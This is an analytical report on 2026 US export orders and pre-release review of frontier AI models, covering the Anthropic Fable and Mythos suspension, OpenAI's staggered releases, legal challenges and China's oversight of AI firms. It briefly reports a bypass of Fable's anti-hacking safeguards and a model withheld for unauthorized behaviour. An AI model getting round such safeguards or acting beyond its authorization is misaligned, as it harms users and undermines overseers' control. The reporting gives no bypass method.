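Officials also learn a good deal about customers. Under the January rule, exporters must identify remote users connected with eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The abandoned diffusion rule would have gone further by warning cloud companies that they might be aiding a violation if they helped a foreign customer train a very large model. Such reporting could eventually show the US government which foreign developers are close to the frontier, but it doesn't let the government stop an American developer from releasing a model.

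### The order of June 12, 2026

In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Fable was a weaker version of Mythos for the general public. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter.

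The letter required a licence to send either model out of the United States or to release it to a foreign national inside the country. The second requirement covered a French engineer working in Ohio, for example, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. An internet connection doesn't show a user's nationality. Within hours, the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans in the United States, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available.

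Lutnick relented in two steps. On June 26, he first let named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that the new letter did not mention Fable. For those few days, officials were deciding, one organization at a time, who could use a private company's product, which is closer to managing a company than to regulating it.

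On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. The model returned with new classifiers, programs that screen requests, which blocked more cybersecurity work. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that some ordinary coding tasks would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, until Anthropic could make the classifiers more accurate. Anthropic also promised the government access to future models before release, information about misuse and resources for joint research. It isn't clear which changes persuaded Lutnick, but the government obtained promises about future models by restricting two current ones, and export control law would not have let it order those promises directly.

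### What set it off

Both sides agree that someone had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking, but disagree about how much this mattered.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials the problem, which could have made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when Anthropic refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who blamed Anthropic's reaction to the warning more than the flaw itself.

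Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow weakness in the model's safeguards that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick. It also said government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant. It argued that if one narrow failure was enough for a recall, the whole industry would have to stop releasing models.

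That last argument is strong, and Anthropic's account is the more specific of the two. The government has never published its assessment, so outsiders can't check whether the danger was as grave as Sacks claimed. But Amazon had little to gain from a false alarm about a company it partly owned. Anthropic also made its statement on the evening of the order, when it said it had received only verbal evidence. It later added classifiers that annoyed paying customers, perhaps because it had found a real problem, or perhaps only because it had to add them to get Fable back.

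Some people suspected that a grudge motivated the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that officials had no plans to impose similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Hegseth was still fighting Anthropic in court over the supply chain risk designation. His reaction doesn't prove that Lutnick shared his motives, but a rule covering every model above some measured level of danger would have been much harder to mistake for revenge.

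### Three things Commerce might have been controlling

Export law restricts exports, so Commerce needed to identify something that Anthropic was exporting. There are three candidates, and restricting each would affect a very different group of people.

| The supposed export | Who would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff with access to the weights, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
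| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain information needed to make or use a controlled item | Lutnick's letter identified no such answers or items |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Commerce has long treated remote use of software as outside export law |

**Weights.** Rozenshtein considers the weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the actual technology. Somebody who obtains them can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards or permission. But customers who use Claude over the internet never receive the weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls. A control on weights would therefore mostly affect some of Anthropic's foreign employees. It might keep out researchers who could fix the safeguards, and over time it would make it harder for American developers to hire from abroad.

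The Act defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Some hacking tools are controlled items, so an answer that helps a foreign user build one could itself be an export. This theory fits the government's stated fear quite well. It also avoids the problem with the weights, since the user certainly receives the answer.

It doesn't justify an order that covers every foreigner and every question, including requests for recipes. To defend such an order, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was what the two sides disagreed about. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the regulations use "required" where the statute uses "necessary". In export law, "required" covers only the part of the information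 that gives a controlled item its controlled abilities, so general programming help wouldn't qualify.

Rozenshtein discussed this theory on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's text made the theory harder to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models by name, without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. BIS has also said that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and most of the answers that worried officials had not yet been generated.

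**Any use.** This is the only reading broad enough to match the order, but it has the weakest legal support. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions since, and they were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. In 2016 BIS added that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, because the person has to learn something about the underlying technology. A Fable user learns almost nothing about how Fable works.

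Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this. If someone with enough access can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to resemble a slow transfer of the model.

The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't read. A skilled person can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The analogy helps foreign users inside the United States more than those abroad, because sending object code to another country is still an export. For users abroad, the stronger argument is that only an answer crosses the border. Distillation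 also takes a huge number of queries, so it would justify limits on bulk use by suspicious accounts much better than a ban on individual foreigners asking single questions.

### The legal grounds in the letter

Both provisions that Lutnick cited have problems. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis. But the letter covered citizens of every country, including close allies, and did not explain what any foreign military intelligence service would do with the models. No earlier order under this provision had applied to every foreign person.

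The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits frontier AI better, but Congress tied it to a standing process in which several departments jointly identify those technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He explained that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same process as licences (S&P Global, 2026). That fairly describes BIS's normal practice, but it is less convincing for a letter that relied on this provision, unless an earlier review had already identified models of this kind.

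Commerce might have used the control list instead. In June 2026 the diffusion rule's entry for model weights was still formally in the regulations, although the administration had told everyone to ignore it. Reviving the entry for one company would have been embarrassing, and the entry covered only weights, which customers don't receive. The Harvard essay also considers economic sanctions, which the Treasury has already used to cut Russian customers off from some cloud services. However, the sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and Anthropic or its customers could argue that a model's answers qualify too.

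Anthropic had a possible defence in the export rules' exception for published software, which the Harvard essay calls plausible. But this defence fits awkwardly with the company's best argument, that customers never receive the model, because Anthropic has not really published a model to customers who never receive it.

Rozenshtein initially judged that the order, unlike the supply chain designation, had a plausible legal basis on its face. Given the letter's text, that judgment seems generous. Commerce could probably restrict access to the weights and might be able to control some answers, but it would have had great difficulty defending the ban it imposed.

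### What Congress thought the law covered

Congress had been working on this question for months. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate apparently has not passed it. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) explains that existing law doesn't explicitly address remote access. If that law already allowed the June order, the bill would have been largely unnecessary. But judges usually give little weight to unenacted bills, and Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that agencies already have.

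US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would probably have made the order lawful. The bill covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary decides that such use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. A French engineer in Ohio using a model on a server in Virginia would fit that definition. Supporters were mostly thinking of Chinese companies renting American chips, but the wording isn't limited to chips.

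It would do much less about how Lutnick used the power. Commerce would have to inform certain committees about planned regulations but wouldn't need their approval, and a private letter to one company might not count as a regulation. A better law would at least specify what level of danger justifies a recall, who measures it and how soon the company can appeal. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar, in which the government could block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protections against political favouritism.

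### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied, called the order a misunderstanding and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed suit in Washington on June 23 and asked the court to cancel the order. Legion is an American company with developers in Canada. It makes software for drafting documents and managing legal cases, and had been building Fable into its products. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud.

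Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on any of these questions. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". That question is still open. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon took months to decide, while this order lasted less than three weeks. An order can therefore do serious commercial damage and end before a court has time to decide whether it was legal.

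Congress didn't get a full explanation either. On June 18 a group of members wrote to Commerce asking for its legal basis and on what principle it distinguished one advanced model from another. At the July hearing Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. He attributed the evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office elsewhere in Commerce. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies.

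Kessler also told the committee that AI companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the president's new voluntary process for sharing models before release. A developer that expects to lose several weeks of sales to such limits has good reason to cooperate beforehand, even if a judge might later overturn them.

### After the order

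Mayer Brown suggested a more orderly approach, in which BIS would decide which technical features make a model dangerous and publish them in a temporary category of the control list. Every developer could then work out whether its next model would need a licence. By early December 2026 BIS had apparently not done this, and it does not seem to have sent a similar order to any other developer.

The November chip rule moved the other way. Along with most of the diffusion rule, it deleted the entry for model weights, so the control list no longer has one. The rule also bears on the legal theory behind the June order. To stop Chinese companies from renting American chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to ship or transfer the chips to a data centre that would rent them out, rather than declaring that renting a chip is an export. That approach is much easier to defend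 legally. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the choice may reflect their caution more than a change of mind at Commerce.

Commerce could still send another letter at any time, but its effect would depend partly on whether the developer could tell which users the order covered. The June order became a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't. A developer that checked its users' passports and locations could keep serving Americans at home, and losing its foreign customers would do less damage than a full shutdown. But these checks would also make it easier for officials to issue narrower orders more often, because they would no longer have to cut off American businesses and voters each time.

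Export controls also work badly on models whose weights anyone can download. The rules exempt published software and technology, and even if they didn't, nobody could recall the copies. A Chinese developer can publish a model from China, where an American licence requirement has little practical force. The power Lutnick used therefore affects almost only developers that keep their weights private. Keeping weights private is also what allows a company to monitor misuse, add safeguards after release or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

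## Review before release and pressure without a legal order

Kessler's "voluntary process" comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. The order sets up pre-release review of new AI models. Companies don't have to take part, and the order gives officials no power to stop a release. But within a month, OpenAI was holding back a finished model because the White House had asked it to.

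### What the order asks for

In May more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, while most of the White House wanted light regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Trump cancelled a signing event planned for May 21 because he disliked the order's text. He said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to PBS. The draft had asked for up to 90 days of review. Industry representatives argued that this would slow releases, and the final order asks for 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

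The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking ability passes a threshold set through a classified testing process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. Because only hacking ability counts, the order would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers. The Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already had broader voluntary agreements with major developers that also cover biological and chemical weapons, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out.

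In the text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports often described the 30 days as a period before public release. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a two-week preview for partners would keep its finished model from the public for about six weeks.

In return, the developer learns whether its model is covered and gets the government's help in choosing the partners. The order also calls for rules to protect the developer's secrets. But the company may face probing questions about its model's architecture and training data, and federal systems holding those details could attract hackers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government also has its own interest in the models it reviews.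 Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to give their staff the most advanced models. The NSA, which sets the threshold, also breaks into foreign networks, so it would get an early look at tools it might want to use.

The order does not guarantee that a developer that completes the review will face no further restrictions. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not forbid officials from imposing such a requirement under another law, so the June export order did not contradict it. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

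### What happened to OpenAI's models

The first test of the review came before the agencies had designed it. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick, whose export order against Anthropic was still in force, had discussed the model with OpenAI's Sam Altman the day before and wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

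OpenAI launched a preview of GPT‑5.6 on June 26 with about 20 partners. It had planned for a staggered release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). By OpenAI's own measure, the model had not reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability. In tests on two web browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems.

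CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, after 13 days of restricted access. When reporters called this a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The reply is legally correct but describes those 13 days poorly. OpenAI told Fortune that it shared customers' names with the government and received feedback, and *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had approved the first users.

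Officials finished the framework for the reviews around the order's August 1 deadline and briefed selected companies on August 4. They decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nvidia attended the briefings, but smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. On September 9, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked Trump to release the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Semafor reported a more basic concern in the industry that companies may not volunteer for a review they know too little about. The threshold tests may have to stay secret, since publishing them could help developers train models to pass them or show attackers what to look for. The case for keeping the confidentiality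 rules or the timetable secret is much weaker.

OpenAI itself chose the later delays it has announced. In August it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, and it told the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra came out on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations. On September 28 OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent at completing tasks but did not meet the company's standard on unauthorized behaviour (Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026)). A test of hacking skill might not have caught that problem. Outsiders can't tell how much the framework influenced either decision, but the company's own safety rules seem to have delayed models at least as much as the government's review did.

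### The cost of saying no

A developer can lawfully refuse a review and release its model the same day. But the government also awards military contracts, licenses chips for data centres abroad, decides who counts as a supply chain risk and can send another export letter. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer questions how voluntary the review is when a developer that stays out risks sudden export controls. The firm reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with such controls in June.

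If review delays a model by *d* days and the model would earn *m* a day, cooperating with the review costs the developer *dm*. Refusing raises the chance of a punitive response by *p*, and that response would cost *L*. The developer should cooperate if *pL* is greater than *dm*.

Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year and its new model would add $30 million a day. A 13-day delay like GPT-5.6's would cost $390 million, and the full 30 days would cost $900 million. The table shows how much refusal would have to raise the risk before cooperation cost less. All figures are illustrative.

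| Government response | Loss | Break-even *p*, 13-day delay | Break-even *p*, 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model off the market for 18 days, as in June | $0.54 billion | 72% | Over 100%, so refusal is always cheaper |
| The same, and 5% of existing business leaves for a year | $3.54 billion | 11% | 25% |
| Wider measures that cost a quarter of a year's revenue | $15 billion | 2.6% | 6% |

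A short ban on one model is therefore a weak threat by itself. The request puts pressure on developers because something worse could follow, such as customers leaving or the government using several powers at once. Officials don't have to mention these powers, because developers saw what happened to Anthropic.

The length of the review matters too. A 90-day wait, as in the draft order, would cost this developer $2.7 billion. In the middle row of the table, cooperating would then be worthwhile only if refusal raised the risk by at least 76 percentage points. By shortening the review to 30 days, the industry made compliance cheaper and the implied threat more effective.

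But cooperation may not lower the risk of punishment much. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Anthropic previewed its model for the government before release and worked with officials to reduce the model's risks, yet still received the export order. If cooperating only cut the chance of punishment from 20% to 10%, *p* would be 10 percentage points. In the middle row, that is slightly too little to justify even a 13-day delay. A government that wants voluntary review to work should therefore avoid punishing companies that took part in it.

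The model leaves out competition. A delay hurts a developer much more if a rival launches in the meantime, and much less if every leading developer has to wait. Refusal is also less risky if the government would hurt itself by retaliating. Rozenshtein thought that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave officials a reason to settle with Anthropic quickly.

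OpenAI's behaviour fits the calculation. Altman told employees that complying was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information. But this doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. It began showing the government GPT-5.6 before the order against Anthropic, and a company that wants federal customers might accept a two-week delay to keep their goodwill.

### When a request becomes coercion

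American officials may criticize a company, ask it for favours and argue that it is behaving dangerously, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats of government action to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban. The Supreme Court set out this limit in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from obscene books. The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, so it wrote to distributors, listed titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship because of how the letters worked in practice, even though the state called them advice.

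The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurer Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously let the case proceed. Judges ask whether a reasonable person would take an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of punishment meant to suppress speech. They consider four factors, none of which is decisive alone: the official's tone, the official's power over the target, whether the target felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

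Hegseth's boycott order of February 2026 comes closest to *Vullo*. He pressed military contractors to drop Anthropic, much as Vullo allegedly pressed insurers to drop the NRA. He had power over the contractors and publicly announced the consequences. Judge Lin later found unlawful retaliation. Hegseth's June remark that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic "out of our building—forever" was only an insult, which officials are free to make.

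The GPT-5.6 request is a harder case. The two White House offices that made it don't regulate OpenAI, nobody has reported an explicit threat, and the White House later denied that OpenAI needed permission. However, Lutnick had shut down a competitor's models twelve days before he spoke to Altman about GPT-5.6, and under *Bantam Books* even a politely worded request counts as coercion if the context makes it a threat. But Altman's public comments suggest that OpenAI disliked the process without feeling it had no choice, so a coercion claim would probably be weak without supporting private messages.

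Kessler's July warning to companies that might skip the voluntary process was more explicit, and it meets most of the test for a threat. A developer would still have to show that he was threatening speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export rules on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. People write and read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody can read model weights in the same way, and selling access to a running model is even less like publishing a text. If a court decided that releasing a model was not speech, the coercion test would not apply.

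Even a developer with a good claim might not sue. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A judge can order officials to stop, but the order would help little if a 13-day delay had ended before the hearing. The company would also be suing officials whose cooperation it needed for its next model. The coercion test therefore protects a company less against a quiet request than against a public campaign like Hegseth's.

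### Putting the power in a statute

Many critics accept some government control over releases but object to the current improvised approach. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Fortune that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton school called it "a backdoor licensing regime". A company has no published standard to meet and nobody to appeal to if a decision goes against it. Three proposals would replace this informal control with a legal power.

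| | Charles Jennings's drug-approval model | Amodei's June essay | Anthropic's October draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Expert reviewers for the government | The government, after an outside assessment | A court, at the government's request |
| What someone must show | The developer: that the model is safe | That the model presents "unacceptable risks" | The government: that catastrophic risk is imminent |
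| Main protection against abuse | The reviewers' expertise | Measures against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" | An independent judge |

Jennings, an AI strategist, called in 2023 for nationalizing "key parts of AI". Under his more recent idea, private companies would keep building and selling models, but the most powerful models would need approval, as new medicines do from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He told Ufberg that a drug company owns its invention but has to convince experts that it will be safe "once it's released in the wild".

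The obvious objection is that review would take too long. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within about ten months of accepting an application, while OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks apart. A ten-month review would outlast several generations of models. AI testers also have no method as reliable as the clinical trials that drug regulators use. Ufberg adds that an AI agency could become politicized or captured by the industry, and that licensing could shut out startups. Supporters can fairly reply that regulators could adopt the FDA's main rule, that the maker has to prove its product safe, without adopting its timetable.

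Amodei's request for protection against arbitrary decisions soon looked wise. But the essay gives the government the final say, and an outside assessment restrains officials only if they can neither choose the assessor nor ignore the result.

By October Anthropic was privately circulating a bill in Congress that would limit the government more tightly, and Politico published it on October 16. The bill would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require the evaluators who test models to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also had reason to distrust a rule drafted by a company it would regulate. The bill would also have overridden some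 state laws, though Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

GPT-6 Astra illustrates the difference between the drug model and Anthropic's bill. In August, OpenAI could say only that it could not rule out critical hacking ability. Jennings's approach would keep the model off the market until OpenAI resolved that uncertainty. OpenAI could launch under Anthropic's bill, because the uncertainty would probably not convince a judge that catastrophe was imminent. Evidence about a new model will often be this inconclusive before release, which is the best argument against requiring the government to prove imminent catastrophe.

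The government's conduct in 2026 is the best argument for involving a court. Lutnick's export letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and a judge would have asked for a reason. A court-based power is also safer constitutionally. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before their release only if the censor had to prove its case, went to court quickly and held the film back only briefly before the ruling. If judges treat releasing a model as speech, Anthropic's bill would have a good chance of being upheld, while a drug-style approval law would be at serious risk of being struck down.

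Between 1938 and 1962, American drug law took a middle course: a company could sell a new medicine unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. A similar rule for AI could give officials 30 days to object to a release, with a judge reviewing any objection within a few weeks. Companies would know the maximum delay, and officials could act on serious doubts without first proving an imminent catastrophe. Officials would need enough skilled testers to finish in time, and Trump's order provided no new money for them.

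Whichever rule Congress chose, a late objection would be much less useful for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies. That is a good reason to review open models more strictly before release. Stricter review would also put the heaviest burden on smaller and open-source developers, many of whom the White House left out of its August briefings.

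## How China steers its private AI companies

Unlike the United States, China already has a compulsory pre-release review. Since August 2023, companies have had to register any generative AI service that could sway public opinion before offering it to the Chinese public. Regulators treat nearly every general chatbot as meeting that condition. The state also holds special shares in parts of some technology companies and invests in others. It presses companies to buy Chinese chips, restricts their staff's travel and can block their sale to foreigners. The leading developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, still belong mostly to private shareholders.

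### Registration before release

To register an AI service, a developer applies to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. They also need 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and the model can get no more than 5% of each list wrong. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as Chinese history and the political system, so a developer can't pass by blocking everything about politics. CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

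The registration rule covers only services for the public in China, so a company can train a model, use it internally or sell it abroad without registering. The Chinese standard mainly concerns what a chatbot tells its users, starting with anything that violates "core socialist values", whereas the American review under President Trump's order concerns hacking ability. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could therefore still pass in China.

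### A board seat for 1%

A special management share, China's version of a golden share, usually gives the state about 1% of a subsidiary but far more influence than a 1% stake normally would. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups taking such shares to demand a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report carried by the NZ Herald. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered online news providers to adopt special management shares, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares*.

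ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot, is the best-documented case. In April 2021 a company owned by a CAC investment vehicle and two other state agencies paid RMB 2 million (about $309,000) for 1% of a domestic subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, according to public records cited in KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. The state could name one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose Wu Shugang, who had supervised online commentary for CAC. Wu gained a say in strategy, acquisitions and the allocation of profits, according to AsiaFundManagers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next*. The state's director may also chair a "content safety committee", according to GW Law.

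At that price the whole subsidiary would have been worth about $31 million, while investors valued ByteDance at well over $100 billion. The subsidiary is only part of the group, but no private investor could have bought a board seat so cheaply. The state was buying control rights, with only trivial cash-flow rights attached.

In January 2023 a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. The subsidiary also appointed a director with the same name as a mid-level CAC official. People who spoke to the Financial Times said the aim was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. Neither this deal nor the ByteDance one is evidence that the state uses these shares to decide which models a company trains. Alibaba develops its Qwen models in another part of the group, and the ByteDance deal came 19 months before ChatGPT's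 release. A content committee could easily start overseeing chatbots, though.

It is also hard to tell how much the state's shares changed the companies' behaviour, because the companies already obeyed regulators. In April 2018, three years before the state took its share in ByteDance, officials ordered the company to close a popular joke app. The founder apologized publicly and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. A state director might speed up such orders or make them unnecessary, but company records show only who sits on the board, so they can't be used to tell which decisions that person changed.

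Research on Chinese state investors in general has produced mixed results. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) ran a field experiment with private equity and venture capital firms. They showed invented investor profiles with randomly varied details to fund managers, and promised to use the managers' answers to match them with real investors. On average the managers disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing firms disliked them most, apparently because they feared political interference. *Special Deals from Special Investors* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) is more positive. It uses the ownership records of all Chinese firms to estimate that the spread of state-connected investors may have raised the private sector's output by 4.2% a year from 2000 to 2019, though that estimate depends heavily on the paper's economic model. Neither study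 isolates 1% shares with special rights, so neither measures how Wu's seat affected ByteDance or its shareholders.

### State money and Chinese chips

The state also buys ordinary stakes in AI developers. Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Griessel's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (2026). In October 2026 the company raised RMB 105.5 billion (about $15.8 billion) in its second funding round. State investors supplied about 27% of that, up from 2% in the first round, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. The national AI development fund put RMB 1 billion into each round.

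The state provided about 19% of the money across both rounds. That implies a first round of roughly RMB 50 billion, in which the national fund was almost the only state investor. If the two rounds together sold a quarter of DeepSeek at similar prices, for instance, that 19% of the money would have bought state investors about 5% of the company. Technology companies invested more than twice as much as the state. Liang kept control by leading the first round himself, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

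Officials push companies toward Chinese chips mostly through private guidance. In 2025 they reportedly told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and kept foreign chips out of new data centres built with state money. The guidance doesn't always work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after persistent technical problems. DeepSeek apparently still wants Nvidia's chips, since the news site iFeng (凤凰网) gives their rising price as one reason the company doubled its fundraising target in October.

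### Permission to travel

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, and in 2026 it extended the practice to private AI companies. Some founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval to go abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Officials choose people by their importance to the country as well as their rank and employer. In September, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that the approval requirement is not a total ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family.

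The published exit rules are narrower than the reported practice. A regulation in force since September 15 lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving if they break export control or technology rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. According to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), officials must normally give the reasons in writing and explain how to seek redress, but they need not do so if notice could affect national security. 宋 and 管 (2026) point out in *841 号令深度解读*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, that the regulation does not generally require people to get approval before travelling. The approvals that AI staff reportedly need must therefore have some other basis, perhaps only informal instructions.

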